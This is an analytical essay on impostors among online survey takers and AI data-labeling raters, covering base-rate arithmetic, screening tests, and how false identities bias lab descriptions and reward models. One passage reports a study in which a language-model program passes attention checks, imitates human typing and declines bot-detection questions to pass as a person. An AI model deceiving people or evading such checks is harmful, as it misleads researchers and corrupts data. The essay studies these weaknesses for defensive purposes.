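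Lynch's team estimated that the share who lied was between 10.5 and 22.8 percent. This appears to be a share of the people who had a reason to lie, although Lab Manager describes it as a share of participants. At $5, claims of a flu shot rose by 10.9 percentage points. The extra claims had to come from the 47.8 percent who would otherwise have reported no shot, and 10.9 is 22.8 percent of 47.8.

Lynch notes that the amount of money didn't matter. Perhaps people who are willing to lie at all will do it for $5. But a labeling account can bring in more than $20 an hour for weeks, and the experiment didn't test payments close to that.

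Hydock (2017), in *Assessing and overcoming participant dishonesty in online data collection*, checked individual claims against records of about 45,000 Mechanical Turk workers who had taken part in earlier studies. He advertised a seven-minute survey that paid 50 cents, with "WOMEN ONLY" in the title, and warned workers that he might reject them if their past answers contradicted this. Of the 240 participants he found in his records, 31 (12.9 percent) had previously said they were men. Nine of the 31 said so again at the end of the survey, so they had probably not read the restriction or didn't care about it. Excluding them lowers the figure to 9.2 percent.

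Hydock then recruited women without saying that the survey was for women. He paid 10 cents for answers to 12 questions in random order, about topics such as age, religion, income and voting, and offered the 50-cent survey to everyone who had answered "female". This time only 4 of the 208 participants in his records (1.9 percent) had previously said they were men. A second pair of surveys, for people over 35, gave a similar result. When the advertisement stated the age requirement, 13 of 124 participants (10.5 percent) had earlier given a younger age, compared with none of 138 when the requirement was hidden.

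Hydock ran the two versions one after the other instead of randomly assigning workers to them. But the open advertisement ran first in the gender comparison and second in the age comparison, so a change in the workforce over time is unlikely to explain the results.

### Why rare traits attract mostly impostors

Women and people over 35 are easy to find, but the same rate of lying does much more damage when the trait is rare, because far more people lack the trait than have it.

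Suppose 10,000 workers see a call for physicians, and the 100 who are physicians all apply. If 5 percent of the other 9,900 falsely claim to be physicians, the vendor gets another 495 applicants, and 83 percent of its 595 applicants are impostors.

In general, let *p* be the share of workers who have the trait and claim it, and *l* the share of the others who claim it falsely. The share of impostors among those admitted is then

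(1 − *p*)*l* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*l*].

The numerator counts the false claims, and the denominator counts all the claims, true and false.

| Share of workers with the trait | Impostors if 1% of the others lie | Impostors if 5% lie | Impostors if 20% lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 8% | 31% | 64% |
| 1% | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 98% | 99.5% |

In the example, about 95 percent of the 10,000 workers told the truth. Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, warn of the same situation, in which most people answer the screening questions honestly but impostors still fill most of the places. In four studies on Mechanical Turk, they found that a substantial number of people misstated characteristics such as their demographics or the products they owned to get into a study. Some knew the criterion because the study announced it. Others worked it out after being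 turned away, or guessed it from similar studies.

The experiments suggest that 5 percent is a modest guess for *l*. The flu experiment gave 10.5 to 22.8 percent. Hydock reported the share of participants who were impostors, so his figures need converting to the share of ineligible workers who lied. In his hidden test for age, 193 of the 700 people who took it qualified. If a similar mix of workers saw the open advertisement, younger workers were about 4.5 percent as likely as older ones to take part. The same calculation for gender gives 16 percent. At Hydock's two rates, if a study required a trait that one worker in a hundred has, between 82 and 94 percent of its participants would be impostors.

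The formula also assumes that everyone with the trait applies. A busy surgeon may ignore an advertisement that someone with no degree and no other work would answer immediately. If only 20 of the 100 physicians in the example apply, impostors make up 96 percent of the applicants who claim to be physicians.

### Claimed service in the US Army

A survey of American soldiers and veterans found proportions close to these. For *Fraud in Online Surveys*, Bell and Gift (2022) hired a well-known market research firm in April and May 2021 to find current and former members of the US Army. The firm drew on panels from several suppliers.

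Bell and Gift tested the respondents in two ways. To answer a question about saluting correctly, respondents had to know the order of ranks and that enlisted soldiers salute first. Respondents also described their careers, including their highest rank, how they had become officers, where and when they had deployed, and what type of unit they had served in. Bell and Gift then looked for careers that federal law or Army rules make impossible.

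Of all respondents, 43.3 percent got the saluting question wrong. Another 35.5 percent answered it correctly but described an impossible career, and 3 percent described a highly improbable one. The remaining 18.2 percent gave believable answers.

The total of 81.8 percent is an approximate count of impostors. A former Army major told Bell and Gift that anyone who got the saluting question wrong had either not read it or not served, so the total may include some veterans who answered carelessly. It also leaves out impostors who made up plausible careers, because they counted as valid.

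About 7 percent of Americans have served in the military. If the firm had invited a cross-section of the country and everyone who had served took part once, every 100 people who had never served would have had to produce about 34 false entries for these to make up 81.8 percent of the total. Bell and Gift wanted only Army respondents, so fewer people were eligible and fewer false entries would have been enough. Some people also appear to have entered repeatedly. When repeat entries are possible, *l* measures false applications per ineligible person, and ten people who each enter ten times add as many false entries as a hundred who each enter once.

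### Hidden criteria and independent proof

A vendor looking for physicians can reduce the share of impostors by advertising where physicians are common, giving others less opportunity to lie, or requiring evidence that is hard for non-physicians to produce.

Advertising on a hospital's staff mailing list raises the share of physicians among readers. If half the readers are physicians and 5 percent of the rest falsely claim to be, fewer than 5 percent of the applicants are impostors. But the vendor then reaches only people on such lists.

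Hiding the criterion reduces *l*. In Hydock's survey of women, it cut the number of impostors per genuine participant by a factor of about 7.6. The same reduction in the example would leave about 65 impostors beside the 100 physicians, or 39 percent of the total. That is much lower than 83 percent, but still too high for a medical project.

Hiding a criterion also doesn't prevent mistakes. In Hydock's records, about 1 percent of workers' answers on age or gender differed from their first answers. If 1 percent of the 9,900 non-physicians ticked "physician" by accident, those 99 people would make up about half of the supposed physicians.

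Screening people this way is cheap. At Hydock's rate of 10 cents per questionnaire, a vendor would spend about $10 on questionnaires for each physician it found. But the method works only if physicians are already on the platform. Others won't join to answer 12 miscellaneous questions for 10 cents, so the vendor has to advertise the medical work and its pay, and anyone who sees the advertisement learns what to claim.

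A vendor with a large pool of workers could ask about occupations at registration, before any project depends on the answers, and require evidence for any later change. Workers would still learn over time which answers bring better tasks. Chandler and Paolacci found that even in short studies, people used an earlier rejection to work out what the researchers wanted.

Independent proof is a stronger test. Wessling, Huber and Netzer, in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation* (2017), describe a study for people who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp, a website where customers rate businesses. Almost 900 workers began the study, and all but 33 dropped out when the researchers asked for a screenshot of the reviews. Some of those who left may have been real reviewers who didn't want to reveal their names or go to the trouble, but most probably weren't. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk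 workers* reports that probable impostors made up between 24 and 83 percent of respondents across the studies in the 2017 paper.

The value of a test depends on how differently it treats the two groups. If real physicians pass with probability *t* and impostors with probability *u*, the share of impostors among those who pass is

(1 − *p*)*lu* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*lu*].

If 100 physicians and 495 impostors take an exam that passes 90 percent of physicians and 10 percent of impostors, 90 physicians and about 50 impostors get through, so impostors make up 35 percent of those who pass. If only 1 percent of impostors pass, that share falls to 5 percent. But if impostors get help and 80 percent of them pass, it rises to 81 percent, compared with 83 percent without an exam. A former manager said Scale AI skipped both tests and degree checks in its work on the Bulba project. A vendor that did this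 with these applicants would accept all 495 impostors.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Health researchers have tried another check, asking people whether they have an invented disease. In *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”*, 1,708 of 6,832 people on Mechanical Turk, or 25 percent, said they had one. All of them had completed at least 500 earlier tasks with a success rate of 95 percent, so a good work record did not rule out false claims.

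The share of respondents who claim a fake condition depends heavily on where researchers recruit. *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality Between Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Ipsos' KnowledgePanel* found that 14.4 percent of the Mechanical Turk sample claimed one, compared with 0.5 percent on KnowledgePanel, a standing panel run by the research company Ipsos. The 14.4 percent is lower than the 25 percent figure from the same research project. The researchers asked about fake conditions again in follow-up surveys, which caught people who had not claimed one the first time.

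A labeling vendor could do the same by listing an invented programming library or medical certificate among the skills a worker can select. Anyone who ticks it has given at least one false answer. The vendor can't tell from that answer whether the worker lied or just ticked everything on the page, and repeating the question gives honest workers more chances to make a mistake.

The reason for a false claim may not matter much to a vendor if the work is bad either way. People who claimed to have a fake condition gave less consistent answers to the health questions and reported worse health on average. Drummey and Kan (2018), in *Do imposters threaten data quality?*, also examined how common misrepresentation is and how it affects the data.

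However, excluding these people can create a different bias. In the comparison with KnowledgePanel, removing those who claimed a fake condition also reduced the number of Hispanic respondents. NORC's review *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) warns that overly strict exclusion can distort results, and cites a study in which suspicious cases sometimes made a sample more diverse. A vendor that sells a diverse group of raters may make it less diverse by removing everyone who fails such a question.

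### Checking a claimed language

For *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014), Ellie Pavlick and colleagues posted paid translation tasks in 100 languages to find out which languages the site's workers could translate. They asked workers which languages they spoke, then checked each claim against whether the worker appeared to be in a country where people speak the language and whether the worker translated words correctly.

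The comparison helps because location and translation can be wrong for different reasons. A Tamil speaker in Toronto may seem to be in the wrong place but will translate well. Someone who lives in Chennai but grew up speaking Hindi may translate Tamil badly despite a convincing location. If a worker is in an unlikely place and also translates badly, the claim to know the language is probably false.

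A worker's apparent location and a correct list of translated words are both weaker evidence of language skill now than they were in 2014. A VPN or residential proxy can make a worker appear to be in any country, and machine translation is now good enough in many languages for someone who knows only English to produce the list. Machine translation is less reliable in languages with little written material online, but vendors will also struggle to find a trustworthy person to write and grade the test in those languages.

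Translating words also doesn't show that someone is a native speaker. A student of Yoruba might translate every word correctly and still not notice that a sentence sounds stiff or belongs to another region. A recorded conversation with a native speaker is a much better test, because a fluent non-native speaker would find it harder to pass than a vocabulary test. But it costs more, and the vendor has to find an examiner it trusts in every language.

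The rarity problem is severe for languages. Suppose a global platform has 100,000 workers, 200 of whom speak a particular language. If only 1 percent of the others claim to speak it, the vendor gets 998 false speakers and 200 real ones. A test that passes every real speaker and 5 percent of the false ones would let through about 50 impostors, one in five of those who pass. Recruiting through a local university or radio station could mean that far fewer impostors apply.

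### Questions only a programmer should be able to answer

Programming is easier to test remotely than most professions. In *Do you really code?* (2021), Anastasia Danilova and colleagues looked for short questions that programmers could answer quickly and non-programmers would find hard, and tried them on people with and without programming skills. A large minority of the workers on the crowdwork site Clickworker who claimed they could program did not meet the researchers' standard.

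The researchers tested the questions on both groups, so they could estimate *t* and *u*, the two quantities that determine whether an exam works. Many exams are tested only on people who have the skill, which shows whether the exam is fair to them but not how many impostors would pass.

Danilova and colleagues also tested the questions on people who were trying to cheat. A non-programmer who searches the internet for answers is much harder to screen out than one who guesses honestly. Their follow-up study, *Testing Time Limits in Screener Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2022), examined time limits as a way to keep cheats from looking up answers.

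A time limit works because recalling an answer is usually faster than looking it up. If a programmer needs 15 seconds and someone who has to search needs a minute, a 30-second limit separates them fairly well. It also fails some competent people, such as slow readers, people with disabilities, and those taking the test in their third language. Both studies predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A chatbot can explain a few lines of code in seconds, so a limit short enough to prevent its use may also exclude programmers who read carefully.

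### Repeated attempts and shared answers

Impostors can also get through screening by trying again. *Assessing Diabetes-Relevant Data Provided by Undergraduate and Crowdsourced Web-Based Survey Participants* describes a 25-minute survey for people with diabetes that paid only 25 cents. The researchers had assumed nobody would bother to lie for so little. Nearly a third of the responses came from duplicate IP addresses, often within seconds of each other. They thought the most plausible explanation was that workers were trying to get past the qualification page.

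If an impostor has a 10 percent chance of passing a test by guessing, five independent attempts give a 41 percent chance of passing at least once. A vendor can limit each account to one attempt, but someone with five accounts can still make all five. Extra accounts therefore help people pass tests as well as collect more tasks.

People who have failed can also tell others what the questions were. Bell and Gift found signs of this in the first round of their Army survey, which ended as soon as someone got the saluting question wrong, so anyone who failed would know which answer to change. From 17 April, the share of respondents who passed the question but described an impossible career rose from 15.4 to 65.9 percent. The researchers suggest that people may have shared the answer online or come back on other devices, or that bots may have been responding.

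In the second round, people who failed could continue for a while before the survey ended, so they couldn't easily tell what they had got wrong. The share who got the saluting question wrong rose from 30.6 to 62.7 percent, and the share who passed it but described an impossible career fell from 49.8 to 13.7 percent. Among people who passed the saluting question, less than a quarter gave a believable career in the first round, compared with 57 percent in the second.

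The two rounds used different suppliers, so some of the change may reflect different respondents. But the total share of invalid answers fell only from 83.7 to 78.9 percent, which suggests that about as many impostors took part both times and that hiding the test mainly helped catch more of them.

Bell and Gift also found at least 73 suspicious repetitions of unusual careers and deployments, in six waves over three days. Only 11 responses in the whole survey came from duplicate IP addresses, so a researcher who looked for cheats only by IP address would have missed almost all of them.

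Labeling exams are more vulnerable to leaks than a three-day survey, because a project may use the same guidelines and assessment for weeks while thousands of workers take it. A vendor can draw each exam at random from a larger set of questions, but this only delays the leak. If each exam draws 10 questions from a set of 100 and people record what they see, the first 20 people will together record about 88 of the questions.

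Writing new questions costs money, particularly in specialist fields where the vendor must pay experts to write and check them. For a small project, the exam could cost more than the labeling.

### Stand-ins and language models

A stand-in takes a test in another person's name. In an ordinary online exam, the vendor receives only the answers, and can't tell from them whether a chemist took the test for their own account or someone else's. A stand-in needs to cheat only once, because the account keeps the qualification afterwards. This is one reason sellers can charge more for an account that is "ready to task".

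It takes effort for an impostor to recruit a chemist to help with an exam, and a chemist who can pass it could presumably earn more by doing the work. Language models have removed much of this obstacle. They can answer questions in many fields at little cost, so an impostor no longer needs a different helper for each field.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (*PNAS*, 2025), Sean Westwood built a program that used a language model to complete surveys on its own, and tested how well it could pass as a person. It passed nearly all the standard attention checks he gave it. It could also keep its answers consistent with an assigned age, background and set of opinions, and it imitated human reading and typing speeds.

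Westwood's result weakens several of the checks above. An impostor in 2021 might claim a rank that didn't fit his years of service, but a model asked to invent a soldier's career could probably avoid that mistake. Some researchers have proposed asking questions that are easy for a model and nearly impossible for a person, so that a correct answer reveals the model. Westwood's program could recognize such questions and decline to answer them, as a person would.

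An attention check tests only whether someone has read the question, so an AI model can pass it without knowing any medicine. Whether a model passes an exam in medicine or organic chemistry depends on how hard the questions are.

Outlier asks experts to write questions that a model will answer incorrectly, so a test that imitates this work can require applicants to beat a model. A chatbot may not help much on such a test, at least if it is no better than the model being tested. If the test instead asks applicants to compare two answers or apply a rubric, a chatbot's judgment may look reasonable. The vendor can't distinguish that judgment from an expert's unless it knows what an expert would choose.

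A vendor could check the writing for signs of AI help, but OpenAI's guidelines for contractors warn reviewers that AI detectors are unreliable. A vendor could also watch for pasted text, but this would miss someone who reads an answer from a second screen and types it.

### Interviews run by AI

Vendors such as Mercor and micro1 interview applicants with AI software. The applicant speaks to a camera, and the software asks questions and assesses the answers. Vendors can therefore afford to interview everyone who applies, which they could hardly do if they paid human experts to conduct the interviews.

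An interview has two advantages over a written exam. The software can ask a follow-up question based on the last answer, so memorized answers are less useful. An applicant who says she treated patients with sepsis might have to explain why she chose one antibiotic over another. The interview also records the applicant's face and voice, which the vendor can later compare with those of the person doing the work.

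Follow-up questions don't stop an applicant from cheating if a helper can hear the questions. A friend in the room or a chatbot on another screen can answer an unexpected question, though the applicant has to wait for the reply and then sound natural reading it aloud. Long pauses may reveal the cheating, but they are also common among nervous people and those speaking a second language.

Interviewing software can also score candidates wrongly. It may accept a vague answer from a confident impostor who uses the right vocabulary, and give a low score to an experienced doctor with a strong accent or a bad microphone. Human interviewers make similar mistakes, but when one program conducts all the interviews, a trick that works for one impostor will work for others until the vendor fixes the weakness.

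Even when an interview accepts few applicants, many of the people it accepts can be impostors. Mercor reportedly claims to accept only 1 to 2 percent of applicants. If 100 of 10,000 applicants for a medical project were physicians, and the interview accepted 90 of them and 60 of the other 9,900, the acceptance rate would be 1.5 percent, but two in five of the people accepted would be impostors. This would happen even though the interview rejected more than 99 percent of the non-physicians, because so few applicants were physicians.

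A vendor could measure how well its interview works by recruiting physicians whose licenses it has verified and people it knows have no medical training. It would pay a bonus to anyone who passes and let half of the untrained group use whatever help they like. No such trial seems to have been published for labeling vendors. Without one, outsiders can't calculate how many of the accepted experts are real, and the vendor may not know either.

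### Whose skill a pass records

If an account has passed a test in organic chemistry, a lab still can't be sure that anyone had the skill to answer the questions, even on the day of the test. A language model may have supplied the answers, or the person taking the test may have learned them from an earlier candidate.

To conclude from an exam that the account owner had the skill, the vendor must know that the owner took the exam personally and without help. An identity check before the exam shows only that the owner was there at the start. Supervision throughout the exam is better evidence, and so is a degree or license that the vendor has confirmed with the issuer.

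A lab usually needs the person now doing the work to have the skill, and a supervised exam or a genuine degree cannot establish that if the account has since changed hands. For example, a Canadian chemist can pass a supervised exam honestly and rent the account to someone else the next day.

In a hypothetical group of 100 accounts that passed the chemistry exam, 10 belong to people who know no chemistry, used a chatbot to answer the questions, and now do the tasks themselves. Another 70 belong to people who passed honestly and still do the work. The owners of the other 20 also passed honestly but have since rented out their accounts, and 12 of the 20 people now using them know chemistry. The vendor can say that all 100 accounts passed. However, 90 of the owners know chemistry but only 82 of the people now working do, and 12 of those 82 never took the exam.

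Removing those 12 taskers would make the vendor's records more accurate but would not improve the answers, unless the lab also needs the account owner's license or background.

A vendor can test the person now working by placing questions with known answers among the paid tasks. A worker who doesn't recognize these questions can't call in a stand-in to answer them, and someone who lacks the skill will begin to fail even if the account's owner passed the qualifying test. The questions have to look like ordinary work and change often enough that workers don't pass them around. They are much easier to write for chemistry, where an answer can be wrong, than for comparisons on which qualified people may disagree.

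If a worker uses a chatbot for every task, the hidden questions measure the worker and the chatbot together. A lab that only wants correct answers might accept that, but a lab paying a chemist to judge its model may get another model's opinion instead, even if the account's owner passed the exam honestly.

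## What AI labs say about their raters, and what false identities do to those statements

When an AI lab publishes research on a model, it usually describes the people who rated the model's answers, for example as American crowdworkers or as professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Readers use these descriptions to judge whose preferences the model learned, or how skilled the people it was compared with were. The lab relies on a platform's records or on what raters report about themselves. If an account is false, the description can be wrong even if the lab wrote it in good faith.

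### Early descriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired and trained its own labelers instead of using a site like Mechanical Turk. It sent them an optional, anonymous survey and told them the results would not affect hiring or firing. Twenty-one responded, and they were more likely to be White and American. They had nothing to gain by lying, unlike people who falsely claim to have had a flu shot to get into a paid study.

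OpenAI used a similar survey for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and describes them as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

But only 19 of the 40 people answered the survey, which asked about nationality. Of those 19, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent, or about three people, American. The other 21 could have been of any nationality, so anywhere from 3 to 24 of the 40 could have been American. Someone using another person's account might also prefer not to answer, even anonymously.

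To choose these labelers, OpenAI had applicants flag sensitive text, rank model answers and write replies to delicate prompts, and researchers assessed their work. It did not choose them by country, because for legal reasons it couldn't hire on demographic criteria. Applicants also stated which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. They had more reason to exaggerate here than in the survey, because this answer could help them get the job.

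OpenAI has published little about its raters since then. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper about whose values this training reflects, notes the lack of detail and uses the InstructGPT paper instead.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the raters for an early Anthropic model. The researchers invited "US-based" Mechanical Turk workers who held the site's Masters qualification, and hired others through Upwork. They had also tried international workers, whose data seemed considerably worse in spot-checks, but the researchers did not study this systematically.

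About 20 workers produced about 80 percent of the data, an average of 4 percent each, so one rented account among them could have put about that share under the wrong name. The researchers judged these workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept in daily contact with a selected group over the messaging service Slack. These checks would probably have exposed someone with poor English, but a fluent worker in Nairobi could have passed them.

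Anthropic's anonymous survey drew more replies than OpenAI's, including 28 from a selected group of around 30. Its published results include gender, age, ethnicity and education but not country, so they don't help confirm that the workers were in the United States. The 2018 figures on suspicious addresses probably don't apply to Anthropic's data, because Amazon had since tightened its checks and Masters may have been more reliable than other workers.

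### Later descriptions

OpenAI described stricter selection for GDPval, a test of AI models on work from 44 occupations. Experts needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and a résumé showing recognition, promotion and management responsibilities (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The paper lists some of their former employers, such as Goldman Sachs and Massachusetts General Hospital, and thanks "vendor partners" without naming them.

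The main text doesn't explain what the background check covered or who carried it out. A criminal records check, for instance, would not reveal an invented career, but a call to a former employer probably would. OpenAI or a vendor may have made such calls without mentioning them.

Google researchers built DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, using 173 raters in the United States and India for one part and 123 in the United States for the other (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). They wanted equal numbers from 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity for the US-only part, but asked raters to report their demographics only after finishing the work. By then, raters had less to gain from a false answer, unless they wanted to match what they had claimed in order to be recruited.

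Academic researchers have collected similar data through Prolific. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk with 21 language models and rate the answers. They sent separate invitations to 33 countries, then asked participants again, in their own survey, where they were born and where they lived. Some participants named countries that had received no invitation, for example because their Prolific details were "outdated or incorrect", and the researchers kept these participants.

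This was a sensible choice for a study that records each person's own answers. It also shows that a platform's country records can be wrong without fraud. Someone who moved from Lisbon to Berlin and forgot to update their profile looks the same in those records as someone who lied.

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) selected annotators with Prolific's nationality screener, then asked them to describe their background and name the culture they knew best. The answers would expose someone who claimed to be Japanese but described growing up in Peru, but not a careful impostor who kept their story consistent. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences in five countries and confirmed that annotators were native speakers of the country's language everywhere except India, where it assigned each annotator to Hindi or English, whichever the person knew better.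 A language check doesn't confirm where someone lives, since a native French speaker may live in Montreal.

| Work | Claim about the raters | Recruitment | Evidence described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia | Upwork and Scale AI | Anonymous survey, 19 replies |
| Bai and colleagues | US-based (Mechanical Turk workers) | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Masters qualification, spot-checks of writing |
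| Patwardhan and colleagues | At least four years' experience in the occupation | OpenAI, with unnamed vendors | Résumé, video interview, background check, training, quiz |
| Aroyo and colleagues | In the United States or India, from varied groups | A rater pool in each country | Raters' own reports |
| Kirk and colleagues | Born in 75 countries | Prolific | Participants' own survey answers |
| *Culturally-Aware Conversations* | Members of particular national cultures | Prolific | Nationality screener, question about background |

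### Four assumptions about raters

Descriptions like these are accurate only if raters live where their accounts place them. An account can show the wrong location if its user connects through a VPN or proxy, or if its owner rents it to someone abroad. Some studies don't need raters to live in a particular country, though. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* asked people to judge what suited the culture they grew up in, so a Brazilian who had moved to London could judge what suits Brazil better than a British tourist in Rio could. A vendor that strictly enforces residence may remove the Brazilian for using a London address.

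Labs also assume that raters have the skills or experience they claim. This assumption fails when raters are impostors, when they cheat on qualification tests, or when someone rents an account without having the owner's skill. In GDPval, experts produced the work that models had to match, and other experts compared the human and model work without being told which was which. Suppose a model would equal or beat 45 percent of the work of real professionals but 80 percent of the work of impostors. If impostors produced a tenth of the human work, the model's score would be 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 80 = 48.5 percent. Readers would credit the model with 3.5 points that came from weaker human work. GDPval's tasks went through an average of five human reviews, which should have caught much of the bad work.

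A third assumption is that each account belongs to a different person. This is false when one person has several accounts or several people share one. If a father and daughter share an account and disagree, the account will seem inconsistent.

Finally, labs assume that the person working has agreed to keep the project secret, which may not be true if the account has been sold, rented or shared. Anthropic put a notice in one of its tasks telling workers that the project was confidential and not to share any details. Anyone doing the task would have seen it, so it could have discouraged leaks even from someone who had signed nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic also discussed the work with raters in shared chat rooms, where anyone using a borrowed login could read the researchers' guidance.

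### When "American" ratings come from elsewhere

Suppose 60 percent of Americans would approve of an answer, but 20 percent of the ratings from supposedly American accounts come from people elsewhere, whose approval rate is 15 points higher. The lab measures 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 75 = 63 percent, which is 3 points too high. In general, the error is *sd*, where *s* is the share of ratings from the wrong place and *d* is the difference in approval rates.

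Collecting more ratings doesn't reduce this error, as in the earlier example of Kenyans on American accounts. With 10,000 independent ratings, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 1 point, so the correct answer would fall outside the lab's range.

The lab also can't correct the estimate just by learning that 20 percent of the ratings are false, because it would need to know how the false raters answered. The measured 63 percent would mean that about 54 percent of Americans approved if all the false raters did, and about 79 percent if none of them did.

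An error like this can also affect training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained a reward model, a program that predicts which answer labelers will prefer, and then trained the language model to earn high scores from it. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a labeler will prefer one of them, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of that preference. At 60 percent the difference is 0.41, and at 63 percent it is 0.53, so a 3-point error raises the preferred answer's advantage in score by nearly a third.

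The damage is greater when opinion is almost evenly divided. If 48 percent of Americans prefer answer A and the same false raters add 3 points, the lab measures 51 percent. The score difference changes from −0.08 to +0.04, so training slightly favors the answer that most Americans like less. A real reward model learns from many prompts, so a few odd ratings on one prompt will have little effect. A consistent difference, such as a taste for more formal answers, is more likely to influence it.

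### When 400 accounts are fewer than 400 people

Suppose a lab has ratings from 400 accounts, but the accounts are run in groups of 10. The ratings within a group are alike because one person enters them or a team follows the same instructions. If *n* is the number of accounts, *m* the size of each group and *ρ* the correlation between ratings in the same group, the accounts provide as much information as

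*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent raters. With 400 accounts, groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 400/5.5, or about 73. If the ratings in a group were identical, it would give 40, one for each group.

The lab would report its results with too much confidence. For an answer that half the raters approve of, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points with 400 independent raters, but about 11 with 73. Two models might be equally good even though one seemed clearly better.

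Even one operator can make a lab's ratings much less reliable. Suppose 360 of the 400 accounts belong to separate people and one team runs the other 40, as a Kenyan manager claimed to have done on Outlier. If the correlation within the team is 0.5, the 400 accounts are worth only about 136 independent raters. The lab would do better to discard the team's accounts and keep the other 360.

Ratings can also be correlated without fraud. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and nine answers produce 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled these pairs together as if they were separate pieces of evidence, the reward model overfitted, learning details of the training data that didn't apply elsewhere. OpenAI solved the problem by grouping the pairs by prompt, which it could do because it knew which prompt each pair came from. A lab with false accounts can't group its ratings by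 operator in this way because it doesn't know which accounts share one.

Many quality checks reward agreement, which makes linked accounts look reliable. For *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), researchers held a qualification round for Mechanical Turk workers in five English-speaking countries. Three workers rated each piece of text, and the researchers excluded anyone who differed significantly from the others more than 20 percent of the time.

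A simplified version with yes-or-no questions shows the effect most clearly. If three people answer separately and each is right 80 percent of the time, each will be outvoted by the other two on 16 percent of the questions, so all three pass. If one person runs two of the accounts and enters the same answers in both, the honest worker will be outvoted on 32 percent of the questions and excluded. The two linked accounts are never in the minority, so both pass.

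The researchers also compared the workers' answers with a researcher's answers on 17 tasks. This check would catch a pair of accounts that gave bad answers, but it would not catch the operator in the example, who is as accurate as the honest worker.

Low agreement doesn't always mean poor work, and a lab that dismissed raters for it would lose some of its best ones. When Anthropic had its crowdworkers review one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing the better answer was harder.

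Unusually high agreement could help reveal linked accounts. Two separate raters who are each right 80 percent of the time should agree on 68 percent of yes-or-no questions, so a pair that agrees on 99 percent is worth investigating. But the lab can check agreement only if both accounts rate the same items. For InstructGPT, most comparisons had only one labeler, to save money.

### Whether a rater's country changes the ratings

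A false location distorts a result only if people in the claimed and actual locations would have answered differently. Aroyo and colleagues designed the larger part of DICES partly to examine such differences, collecting 60 to 70 ratings of each of 990 conversations from raters in the United States and India. But most of their paper is about the smaller American part, where the rater groups are better balanced and every rater judged all 350 conversations.

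Within the United States, they found that some ethnic groups agreed among themselves more than others did. Latine raters agreed significantly more on one measure, and White raters did on two others. They also cite earlier studies in which raters' first language, age and education affected the performance of models that detect abusive language. In another study, African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from raters in neither group. This is good evidence that background affects ratings, but it doesn't show how much an Indian worker using an American account would change a result.

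In PRISM, people from different backgrounds also asked models about different things, though the differences were limited and every topic attracted a mixed group. This matters because workers may write training prompts as well as rate answers. Labelers wrote about 11,300 of the 12,700 prompts in the first stage of InstructGPT's training. Someone using a false account can therefore influence which subjects a model is trained on, as well as which answers it is trained to prefer.

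*PLURAL* (2026) tested whether people in three countries liked a model built with its dataset of values from around the world. Prolific participants compared the model's answers with those of an ordinary version without knowing which was which. They preferred the new model with probability 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the Brazilian figure was not significantly above chance. Some described its answers as "quintessentially Indian" or in line with Japanese virtues.

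This suggests that data chosen with culture in mind can produce a model that people in some countries prefer. It doesn't isolate the effect of the raters' country, since the new model may also have been better in ways people anywhere would notice. The researchers also wanted evaluators in Malaysia and Zimbabwe but couldn't find enough on Prolific. When genuine participants are that scarce, a few impostors could make up a large share of a sample.

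False locations can also make countries seem more alike than they are when such studies rely on where raters say they live. If approval is 60 percent in the United States and 75 percent in India, and a fifth of the "American" raters are really in India, the measured gap is 12 points instead of 15.

### Whether good labels make identity irrelevant

A vendor could reply that a lab is buying ratings, and that if the ratings are good, it doesn't matter who produced them. The InstructGPT research partly supports this. OpenAI hired a second set of labelers from the same vendors, without a screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labelers who had trained it. OpenAI also divided its training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6 percent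 of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for labelers whose ratings they had learned from.

Replacing one group of labelers with another therefore made little difference. But the new labelers came from the same vendors, and the experiment didn't compare Americans with Filipinos or real experts with impostors. Average results can also hide a problem confined to a few prompts. In the data used to train the reward model, 7.7 percent of prompts asked for opinionated content and 1.1 percent for a moral judgment. If raters with false identities caused the 3-point error only on the opinionated prompts, the overall average would change by 0.2 points, too little to notice.

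The vendor's argument is strongest for answers that someone else can check, such as mathematical proofs. If a program passes a thorough set of tests, the lab loses nothing when the programmer claimed to live in Toronto but actually lives in Nairobi.

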